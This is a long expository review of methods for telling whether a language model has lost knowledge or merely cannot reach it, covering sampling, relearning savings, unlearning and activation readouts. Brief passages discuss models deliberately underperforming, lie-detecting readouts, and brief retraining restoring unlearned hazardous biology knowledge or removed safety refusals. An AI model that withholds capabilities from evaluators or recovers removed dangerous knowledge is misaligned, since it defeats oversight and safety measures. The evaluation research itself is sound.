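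An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times, and use the same settings for the reference model. Inconsistent answers are still informative when a question has many possible answers. A model that correctly names an obscure musician in two of eight attempts probably has some information about him, but two correct answers out of eight on a yes/no question are no evidence that the model knows the answer.

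Pacing has no direct counterpart in AI models. A model's weights don't change between requests, so waiting longer won't help it recover. Letting the model write more before it answers is the nearest thing to giving it extra time. Frequency is also a poor guide, because rare facts fail first when random damage weakens a model and are harder to access even in undamaged models.

Cues carry over best, provided they don't give the answer away. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) gave small models a few facts related to each question but removed any that contained the correct answer. Given these facts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.6% on four sets of questions when it answered directly. It averaged 38.2% with RECITE, in which a model first writes out what it knows about the subject. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, accuracy rose only from 18.0% to 19.8%. Either most of the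 missing answers were not in the model, or reciting did not retrieve them.

A cue can also let a model deduce an answer it never stored. To check for this, the evaluator can give the same cue to a comparable model known to lack the fact. If that model also answers correctly, the recovery is not evidence of stored knowledge.

### Knowledge profiles

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used several questions about each fact to separate missing knowledge ("empty shelves") from knowledge that a model can't reach ("lost keys"). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. They tested each fact as follows:

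- *Completion.* The model sees the article's text up to the bassist's name and continues it.
- *Contextual question.* The model sees the same text, followed by a question asking who the bassist was.
- *Direct questions.* Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist without the article.
- *Reverse questions.* Two more give the bassist's name and ask for the band.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. If c answers were correct and i incorrect, the grade was

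g = c / (c + i)

A model passed a question if g was above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues called a fact *encoded* if the model passed either the completion or the contextual question without writing any reasoning before the answer. They called it *known* only if the model passed all four of the direct and reverse questions.

This gives five profiles. An encoded fact may be known without thinking, known only with thinking, or not known. A fact that is not encoded may still be known with thinking, probably because the model inferred it, or not known. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts.

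| Model | Encoded | Known directly | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Thinking reduced the share they could not recall to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 falls outside the 95–98% range, although it is newer than GPT-5. All these models now have stronger successors, so the exact percentages are out of date.

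In their Gemma3 results, recall appears to improve with model size, although they conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. The smallest model directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the share rose with each size, to 24%, 37% and 47%. The number of unrecalled facts grew mainly because the larger models had encoded so many more.

### How strict the definitions are

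A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four of the others. These criteria would create a gap between encoded and known facts even if every test were equally easy. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the rest, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴).

Real results are not fully independent, but the rule clearly affects the size of the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore failed in both directions for only about 8%, counting a direction as failed if it missed either wording. GPT-5 could still answer both questions in one direction for most of the facts that seem inaccessible.

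A model might pass the encoding tests without having stored the fact, because the text before the missing name averages 116 words and may make some answers easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro select facts that the context did not give away, and it rejected about two thirds of the candidates at the checking stage. But this selection relies on a language model's judgement of what other models can guess.

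The smallest Gemma3 model saw the same text and passed for only 14.3% of the facts, so few of the answers can be obvious from the context. However, a stronger model may be better at inferring the rest. Lucky sampling is unlikely to explain the frontier models' results, because they still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark was 0.99, which requires all eight answers to be correct when eight are gradable. A model could still pass by making the same good inference eight times.

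Evaluators could measure such inference by writing similar passages about invented people and places, with answers that follow as plausibly from the text. Any success would have to come from context. An evaluator studying a compressed model could also compare the contextual question with the direct question alone. The two are worded almost identically, so a fact the model gets right only with the article in view is better evidence of an access failure than one it gets right on the completion test but wrong on a reverse question.

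### Rare facts and reversed questions

Fact popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results were as follows:

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts known directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
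| Encoded facts known with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

In a patient, a strong frequency effect would suggest that stored knowledge is damaged. In the model, the effect appears mostly among facts it has already produced in context. A model that answers only the questions about well-known compounds has therefore not necessarily lost its knowledge of obscure chemistry.

Part of the difference may arise because encoding rates are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap between the two groups. An obscure fact might be stored more weakly than a popular one and still pass easily when the model is given 100 words of the original article.

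Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. Earlier researchers called this the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer a question that starts from B. But when the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models know the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

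Multiple-choice results can't establish that the model can recall Love and Money from Bobby Paterson's name. If the band is one of the options, the model can start from its name and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which requires only the association from band to bassist. The information is still in the model, so failing the open question is an access failure, but the model may be able to use that information only when it already has the band's name.

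Wording had no detectable effect in any of 104 comparisons between pairs of questions. These tests compared overall success rates, so they don't show that the same facts passed under both wordings. As with the puzzles about people in a line, failures on one wording could cancel out failures on the other.

### What reasoning recovers

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded but not directly known facts in models trained to reason before answering. The corresponding share for facts that were not encoded was at most 20%. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations, using the example of where the band Oasis played its first show:

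- *More varied answers.* The model is wrong eight times out of eight without thinking, but thinking makes its answers vary and two of the eight happen to be right.
- *Inference.* The model recalls that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and makes a good guess.
- *Easier recall.* Writing about the band's early days helps the model retrieve a fact it had stored.

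More varied answers cannot explain the results for the reasoning models. Thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time, whereas greater variety alone should have made them less consistent. The three larger Gemma3 models, which had no reasoning training and were only told to reason step by step, did become less consistent. Counting a single correct answer as a recovery could therefore mislead an evaluator, especially with models that lack reasoning training.

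Inference is harder to rule out. The low recovery rate for unencoded facts suggests that inference plays a smaller part, but the strongest models had few such facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, they made up about 2% of the set, or roughly 40 facts. A model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer.

Reasoning can fail to recover a fact that a compressed model still has, because compression often harms long reasoning more than short factual answers. If the contextual question restores the answer and reasoning does not, damaged reasoning is a likely explanation.

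### One fact in several stores

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, suggest that a model may store the same fact separately for different tasks, whereas the argument so far has assumed that a fact is either in the model or missing. They tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, across six tasks and 105 versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model saved during training. The tasks included open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice and judging whether a statement was true.

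If all tasks draw on one store of facts, a fact the model can retrieve for one task should be available for any other task it can do. Elhelo and colleagues counted the model as able to do a task once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts for that task. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, the model had not retrieved the fact for the second task by the expected point. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

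However, a single store could produce many of these failures if some facts were stored more strongly than others. A weak memory may be enough to pick "Paris" from four options but not to write it. The results fit this account. Facts that had appeared on a writing task appeared on time on a second task in 40–90% of cases, compared with only 3–42% for facts that had appeared on a choosing or judging task. These ranges exclude cases where the second task was judging statements. The evidence for separate stores would be stronger if one fact were easier to retrieve with an open question and another by filling in a blank.

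Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the logarithm of the right answer's probability was the sum of one number for the fact and one for the task. They found that it wasn't, and departures from this rule explained 23% of the variance in the final model. This isn't decisive either. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so facts of different strengths bunch together on easy tasks, which would break the rule even with a single store.

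Their lesion experiments are more persuasive. They trained a search to find attention heads and feed-forward units whose removal would reduce accuracy on one fact in one task, without affecting the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task. On the official languages of countries, these lesions lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on everything else changed by at most 8%, even with wordings that the search had not used.

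The search might still have found separate routes from a shared store to each task. To test whether the chosen parts carried the fact, Elhelo and colleagues blanked out the country's name in the question and set the activity of these parts to what it had been when the name was visible. This restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy. But that activity could include an answer other parts of the model had already retrieved, and the researchers accept that the chosen parts may not contain the whole fact.

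They then let damaged models reason before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, lesions to the parts of Gemma-2-9B used for a task lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Lesions to parts used for another task hardly affected direct answers, but lowered accuracy with reasoning by 11–31%. The 11–31% range uses the most harmful of these other lesions for each fact, which exaggerates the effect if the scores are noisy. Still, the pattern suggests that reasoning can retrieve a fact through parts of the model that normally serve other tasks.

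The researchers had disabled something in these models, yet reasoning restored much of the lost accuracy. A recovered answer therefore shows that the information is still somewhere in the model, but not that the model is undamaged. If a compressed model can complete an article about a chemical but fails questions about it, compression may have destroyed one of several stores of the information, or one route from a shared store. A developer who tests only one task could likewise conclude that a fact had been erased when the model could still produce it in another way.

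### Refusals as a separate outcome

A model may also refuse to answer, and if the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, the scores can look exactly like those of a model that has lost a specific capability. Suppose a reference model gets 80% on both chemistry and physics. A new version still gets 80% on physics, but its chemistry score falls to 44% because it refuses 45 of 100 questions and answers 44 of the other 55 correctly, which is still 80% of those it attempts. The refusals may persist in every answer format, and general degradation would not be expected to cause such a large fall in one subject.

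The evaluator should report the refusal rate (45%), the accuracy on attempted questions (44 out of 55, or 80%) and the overall accuracy (44%). If the model had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 44% to 89%. The 80% may not represent its accuracy on the full set, because the refused questions could have been harder or easier than the rest. Scoring the reference model on the same 55 questions provides a useful comparison. If it also gets about 80%, there is no sign of a decline on the questions the new version attempted, but if it gets 95%, the new version has a problem besides refusal.

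Calderon and colleagues excluded responses from their grades if the model didn't attempt an answer or the grader couldn't verify it. This made little difference, since these and partly correct responses together made up less than 5% of the total. But under their formula, a model gets a perfect grade on a question it answers correctly once and refuses seven times. That rarely matters for facts about bands and films, but in hazardous chemistry, refusals could leave the grade based on very few answers, or remove the questions the evaluator most wants to study.

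A version without safeguards can show what the model would have answered. If a separate filter blocks requests, the developer can switch it off for the test without changing the weights. Comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with the more restricted Claude Fable 5.2 works similarly, as long as the evaluator excludes answers that another model gave in Fable's place. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse, the comparison requires a version without that training. That version's weights will be different, so a higher score could reflect other effects of the training as well as the absence of refusals.

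Prompting is less conclusive when a model may be underperforming deliberately, because hints, new wordings and requests to reason all depend on the model's cooperation. A correct answer shows that the model could produce it, but if these prompts fail, the model may lack the knowledge or may still be withholding it, and more prompts of the same kind may not show which is true.

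## Recovering the ability by brief retraining

Besides prompting, an evaluator who can change a model's weights can briefly retrain the model on the ability it seems to lack and see how quickly that ability returns. If a compressed model relearns chemistry much faster than a similar model that never knew any, some of the knowledge probably survived compression.

### Savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described the same effect in human memory in 1885. People relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, and psychologists call the difference *savings*. For a neural network, it can be defined as

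savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps a matched model needs to learn for the first time)

where a step is one update of the weights. If the damaged model needs 40 steps to reach a chosen score and the matched model needs 200, savings is 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. A value near 0 means that the earlier learning gave no advantage.

The matched model must never have learned the chemistry. Suppose the evaluator used another compressed copy that had also learned it, and that copy took 50 steps to retrain. Savings would then seem to be only 0.2, although both copies might have retained nearly all of the chemistry.

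The damaged model may also have become worse at learning in general, which would make surviving knowledge look lost. To check, the evaluator can teach it invented facts of the same kind. If the model needs 200 steps to learn the chemistry and 1,000 to learn the invented facts, that suggests some of its chemistry knowledge survived.

Some experiments measure how much of an ability returns instead of how fast. They must test different facts from the ones they retrain, because any model can repeat what it has just learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, added that the tested facts should not be guessable from the retrained ones. For example, a model that relearns where a company is based could guess where its employees work.

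### Matching everything except the fact

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it is used to the names and the style of question, even if it has kept nothing of the fact itself. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these effects by giving copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model different histories with the same invented facts. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, the histories were as follows:

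| History | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The control model's training therefore included both words but never linked them. Zhou rotated the facts through all the histories so that no history had easier facts than the others. Zhou then trained all the models on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, and retrained them on the correct answers.

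The models with the "learned" history needed about 0.69 fewer steps than the controls to give the right answer a 90% probability. Learning completely new facts took just under four steps, so the difference was about 18% of that. The "wrong" history gave no detectable advantage over the control, which suggests that practice with questions about Myrorak's element was not enough. But having learned "queltrium" may have slowed those models down and hidden a benefit from the practice.

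The 18% partly reflects a head start, because the "learned" models' odds of giving the right answer were still about 1.5 times those of the controls when relearning began. Zhou's main measure avoids most of this problem by comparing how much each model gained from its own starting point. By that measure, the "learned" models still gained more than the controls in all three training runs.

Zhou tried to make the models forget more completely, but the training that achieved this also wrecked their ability to predict text. Two models can't be compared fairly if their scores match only because both have been ruined. According to Zhou, Lee and colleagues had earlier matched the behaviour of a model that once had an ability to that of a model that never had it, and the first still regained it faster than the second learned it.

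### Savings without the original skill

Even well-controlled savings in retraining may come from something much simpler than the lost ability. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. A model switched from German to French soon predicted German text from speech no better than from shuffled audio.

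When the researchers retrained the model on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than one trained on English and then French. From these figures, early training on English saved only about 2% of the steps, so most of the benefit came from the early training on German in particular.

The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers with those of the French-only model. These layers process the sound before the model separates it into distinct speech sounds. The model had therefore kept something useful for learning German, but this is not evidence that it still knew German words. Similarly, savings of 0.14 in chemistry might come from familiarity with the notation.

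### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give much stronger evidence that the knowledge survives. They trained a model from scratch on statements giving the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new people.

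Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. The stage lasted 62,500 steps, so almost all of the drop happened in the first 0.25% of it.

The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for a copy from the end of training. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so this one must have kept most of the facts throughout.

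The drop is measured by whether the first token of the answer was right, and the recovery by whether the whole answer was right. The second measure is stricter, so the comparison, if anything, understates the recovery.

Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*, and they summarise their explanation as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

*Task alignment* is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The plus sign is misleading because alignment can't make up for missing knowledge, so multiplying alignment by knowledge would fit better. If a model knows 96% of the facts but can use only a tenth of them on the task, it scores about 10%.

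The same study gives a less convincing example from safety training. Some fine-tuning had made a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, but after training on ten refusals it again refused about 99% of them. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the original safety training had survived. But refusing is a single habit that a model might pick up from ten examples, whereas it couldn't learn one person's birthday from ten other people's. The right control would be to give the same ten refusals to a model that had never had safety training.

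### When new training brings old facts back

Old facts can return even without any retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and gave each group a separate set of possible answers to each question. For example, people in group A came from one set of cities and people in group B came from another. The researchers then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's set.

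The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Recall of group B stayed mostly intact. An evaluator who tested the model when recall of group A was lowest would have seen a clear selective failure and could easily have mistaken it for a specific loss.

When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of both groups declined slowly instead.

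To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network in which each fact links a *key*, which stands for the question, to an answer. The key of a fact is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e is a random direction for that fact alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns, for instance, are alike except for the person's name. The collapse and recovery then happen in four steps:

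1. Learning a new fact also moves the network's internal state for each old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The random parts hardly overlap, so this overlap is about α.
2. The new answers all come from one set, so the new facts push in a common direction. The states for all the old facts shift together towards that set, and group A's answers lose out.
3. The network rescales every state to a fixed length, so a large common shift squeezes the part that identifies the fact. If the shift is three times as long as that part and at right angles to it, the identifying part is only 1/√(1 + 3²), or 32%, of the total length.
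4. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart too. Further training therefore reduces it, and many of group A's answers come back.

Without the rescaling, the small network never recovered group A. In the larger model, the researchers subtracted the average change in output scores for old facts of the same type. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes that differed from fact to fact. Palit and colleagues regard that decline as the lasting loss.

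They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on real text. Some copies learned about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Others learned who made certain real products. Recall of older facts dropped in both groups, but it recovered only in the copies that had learned about invented people.

The proposed explanation is that a product, unlike an invented name, gives a clue to its maker, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. With products, the common shift would keep helping the model choose among the new answers, so training would not tend to remove it. This explanation needs more testing because the two sets of facts also differed in other ways and the researchers tried only one pretrained model.

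Old facts that don't return on their own may still be in the model. Removing the strongest direction from each matrix's weight changes brought back most of the old facts, even in the copies that had learned about products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

If a model starts failing after further training, the evaluator should test several saved copies, including later ones. In these experiments, the timing of the model's lowest performance depended on how well it had learned the new facts, not on a fixed number of steps, so evaluators can't rely on a standard waiting time.

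### Relearning after unlearning

In spurious forgetting, the failure is a side effect of learning something else. Developers may also cause a failure on purpose by training a model to forget chosen material, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. This is called *unlearning*. Brief retraining can help show whether unlearning erased the information or only blocked access to it.

When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, accuracy on other removed facts returned to 88% of its original level. This figure isn't corrected for guessing, which could inflate it. If the original model scored 80% on a four-option test, for example, the retrained model would score about 70%, recovering 83% of the original accuracy above chance. Even that would be strong evidence that the unlearning methods had mostly blocked access to the information rather than removed it.

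They also found that unlearning can look more robust when tested on facts taught in a short extra round of training than on facts from the main training run. Many controlled experiments use invented facts for good reason, but success at removing those facts may not carry over to what a model learned in its main training.

It would be natural to assume that retraining on a related subject brings back the most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences mattered more. They used a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and then been through unlearning for ten of them. They tested whether it could still give the forgotten authors' full names after retraining on one of two sets of questions:

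- *Same subject.* These asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- *Same form.* These asked for full names, but of different authors.

Under all three unlearning methods, the questions with the same form restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did, even though only the latter contained those names.

Unlearning had apparently suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names. After retraining on that phrasing, the model produced the names again. This is consistent with evidence in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) that unlearning mostly alters a model's later layers.

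The retraining didn't supply the names, so their return is still good evidence that they had survived. But the speed of their return is a weaker measure of how much survived than the savings formula implies, because it also depends on how closely the retraining sentences resemble the suppressed ones. If a model relearns physics faster than chemistry, the evaluator should check whether this is because the physics questions had a more uniform style.

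A failed recovery is even harder to interpret. Someone who had tried only the questions about the same authors could have concluded that the names were gone.

Yoon and colleagues also criticise an earlier benchmark that found subject matter to be the main factor. The benchmark used one training pass through each set of texts, so larger sets gave the model more updates. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared, and in one test meaningless filler text did about as well. However, this comparison scored answers by how many words they shared with the original model's, so a recovered stock phrase could raise the score even if the model recovered no facts. The experiment with authors is more reliable because it accepted only answers that contained the exact full name.

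In a further test, the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. Retraining on questions in their original form then brought back far fewer names, or none. The unlearning had either removed the names themselves or blocked them in a way that this retraining could not undo.

### Models that never saw the material

All these tests would be easier to interpret alongside a model known to lack the information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to providing one in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects.

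The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed. Performance on the dangerous-biology questions stayed low through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Models that had seen the material and then had their knowledge of it suppressed regained the ability much sooner. Since the retraining text covered the subject, a slow rise in the filtered models' scores could have been ordinary learning.

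Training on unrelated text distinguished the filtered models from the suppressed ones more clearly. The suppressed models' scores on the biology questions rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The text could not have taught the suppressed models the biology, so they must have had the knowledge already.

Testing whether knowledge is truly absent also requires questions that can't be answered without it. On the original multiple-choice test, someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, just four points more than this strategy, which requires no knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used likelihood scoring without showing the model the options, and the filtered models did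 no better than chance on that version.

Filtering does not remove all the relevant knowledge. A filter based on keywords and a classifier may miss relevant documents, and the filtered models still knew some general biology. They could also answer many of the dangerous-biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so they lacked the facts more than the ability to use them.

Few developers will train a second large model just as a control, but they can still check a retraining test on a small model trained on filtered data. If retraining seems to "recover" knowledge that the small model never had, it must be teaching the answers or making them easier to guess.

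### Fast, slow and partial recovery

Fast recovery is strong evidence of an access failure if the tested facts were not in the retraining data and a model that never knew them doesn't improve in the same way. It doesn't show what was blocking the knowledge, because a model that deliberately withheld its answers might recover just as fast as one whose task alignment had slipped. If the evaluator retrains the model on the same facts being tested, fast relearning shows that something useful survived, but it may be only a low-level trace like the one in the speech models.

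Slow recovery is weaker evidence of a specific loss. It is some evidence if the model learns unrelated new facts at a normal speed but takes as long as the control to relearn the old ones, even with several kinds of retraining material. Otherwise, the retraining may have had the wrong form, or the damage may have slowed all learning.

Partial recovery has to be compared with what the same retraining does for the other models. Suppose a damaged model reaches 65% on untrained facts after retraining. A model that never knew them reaches 30% after the same retraining, and the reference model reaches 80%. The share of the knowledge recovered is then roughly

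(65 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.70

Different retraining might recover more of the missing 30%. The evaluator can retrain several copies of the model on different groups of facts and test them all on the same remaining facts. Any facts that every copy gets wrong may be gone or more deeply blocked. If the copies fail on different facts, the damage has more likely weakened many facts without erasing them.

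## Reading the model's internal activations

Retraining can restore a missing ability, but it changes the model and may teach the ability from scratch. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can instead look for the missing answer in its *activations*, without changing the weights. Activations are lists of numbers, one list for each token, that each layer updates as the model processes a prompt. If the activations contain the right answer but the model writes a wrong one, the failure probably occurs in a later step.

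### How a linear readout works

The usual tool is the linear readout. For a question with four options, this simple classifier gives each option k a score

s_k = w_k · x + b_k

where x is the list of activations at one layer, and w_k and b_k are numbers that the researcher fits on questions with known answers. The option with the highest score is the prediction. The researcher then checks the readout on questions that played no part in the fitting. This matters because activations have so many dimensions. A readout with 1,024 numbers to work with can usually fit about a thousand examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

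A readout can also do well on new examples because the readout itself has learned the task. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For example, a researcher testing whether a model represents parts of speech would also train the same kind of readout on arbitrary word labels, with "dog" always in class 3 and "run" always in class 1. The model can't have represented labels made up afterwards, so any success on the control task comes from the readout memorising words. The result on the real task is informative only if the readout does clearly better there than on the control.

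Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, warns that readouts can also recover information that a model does not use. This could happen at the last step, where a language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) as scores of 5, 4 and 3. If a change in the activations raises every score equally, a readout can detect the change but the output stays the same.

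*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on this point. Its two bounds are hard to compare because the output bound holds the prompt fixed and the activation bound does not. But the simple argument is enough to show that a model's activations can contain information that its output does not reveal.

### A ternary model near chance

Malik and colleagues used readouts to find out why their three-valued Qwen model scored only 24.3% on MMLU, compared with 44.7% for the original. They fitted the readouts to the final layer's activations on 8,000 practice questions and tested them on all 14,042 MMLU questions. The readout got 43.8% right for the original model and 26.2% for the compressed one, where guessing gives 25%. After correction for guessing, the compressed model retained only about 6% of the readable information. The standard error is about 0.4 points,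 so this remainder is probably not due to chance.

The readout seems to have worked. It scored 100% on artificial activations that contained the answer and about 25% on those that did not. The compressed model's activations also varied in about as many directions as the original's, so they had not all collapsed into the same pattern. Malik and colleagues conclude that much of the specialist knowledge is missing, not just blocked at the output.

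That is a reasonable first guess, but I give it less weight than Malik and colleagues do. Their readout had to predict the letter of the right option, and the letters may be the problem. Before a final round of fine-tuning, the compressed model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. When Malik and colleagues ignored letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the original model scored 27.0% and the compressed one 27.3%. The original model therefore did better on MMLU only when it answered by letter. Compression may have destroyed the model's ability to connect an answer to its letter, whether or not it also destroyed the facts. We can't tell from the full-answer scores whether the facts survived, because the original model's score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

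A linear readout of the final layer can miss information in other ways too:

- *It may be in an earlier layer.* Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, told a Gemma model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer. A readout found the right answer 85% of the time at layer 24 of 43, but did little better in the last layers than on questions the model didn't know.
- *It may not be linear.* Suppose that the answer is "yes" when two activations are both high or both low, and "no" otherwise. No weighted sum of the two can separate these cases. In small artificial networks, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found that more flexible classifiers could still detect traces of a suppressed feature.
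- *The prompt may not have called it up.* Activations show what the model computes for one prompt. A fact that sits in the weights but plays no part in that computation leaves nothing to read.

Even if the information is gone, the readout can't show whether general degradation or a specific loss removed it. General degradation clearly played a part here, because the compressed model's perplexity on ordinary text was about three times the original's. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that longer training after compression might have recovered more, but they did not test this.

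### A count that does not reach the answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) reached the opposite diagnosis for a much simpler failure. The prompt listed the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times it appeared. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Yet a readout of the 1B model's activations predicted the correct count from the first layer onwards, explaining over 99% of the variance.

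To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh applied the models' output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. In the 1B model, the feed-forward network in layer 14 changed the leading number from 12 to 8. In the 3B model, the feed-forward network in layer 26 changed it from 10 to 14. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that a late block overwrites it.

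The readout may have picked up the length of the prompt rather than a count of the repeated word. Venkatesh fitted it on 13 lists of 3 to 15 words, each with one word repeated throughout, so the count always equalled the length of the list. Before the first layer, the share of variance explained was −0.17. A readout with no information gets this score if it predicts each count as the average of the other twelve, since 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17. The score is near-perfect after a single layer, which seems early for counting repetitions of a word but not for registering the length of a prompt. The readout also worked on lists of different words.

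Qwen2.5-3B, one of the better models, showed signs of relying on the length of the list. It counted ten apples correctly, but when one of the ten words was "banana", it still answered 10. A better test would keep every list at 15 words and vary how many of them are "apple".

For the original lists, the length is the right answer, so the models had the information they needed. The claim that a block overwrites that information is weaker, at least for the 1B model. Before layer 14, the leading number was 12 whether the list had 7 words or 15, so the block mostly replaced one wrong number with another. Switching the block off never corrected a wrong answer, and it changed a correct 8 to a 7.

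The evidence from the 3B model is better. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words. The model then gave the right count for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. It also counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Even the 1B model gave the right answer for ten repetitions of "1" or "0". None of these changes supplies the answer, so even without any readout they are good evidence of an access failure. The internal measurements add a rough idea of where the fault is.

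### Internal and expressed knowledge

The counting study asks whether a model contains an answer that it doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how common this is for facts. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and counting how often the correct one gets the higher score:

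K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The definition works with any method of scoring answers. To measure external knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues used the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would answer "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. To measure internal knowledge, they used a linear readout of the activations after the model had read the question and the answer.

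One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and ranking the answers by probability put only three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the readout got all eight.

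The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

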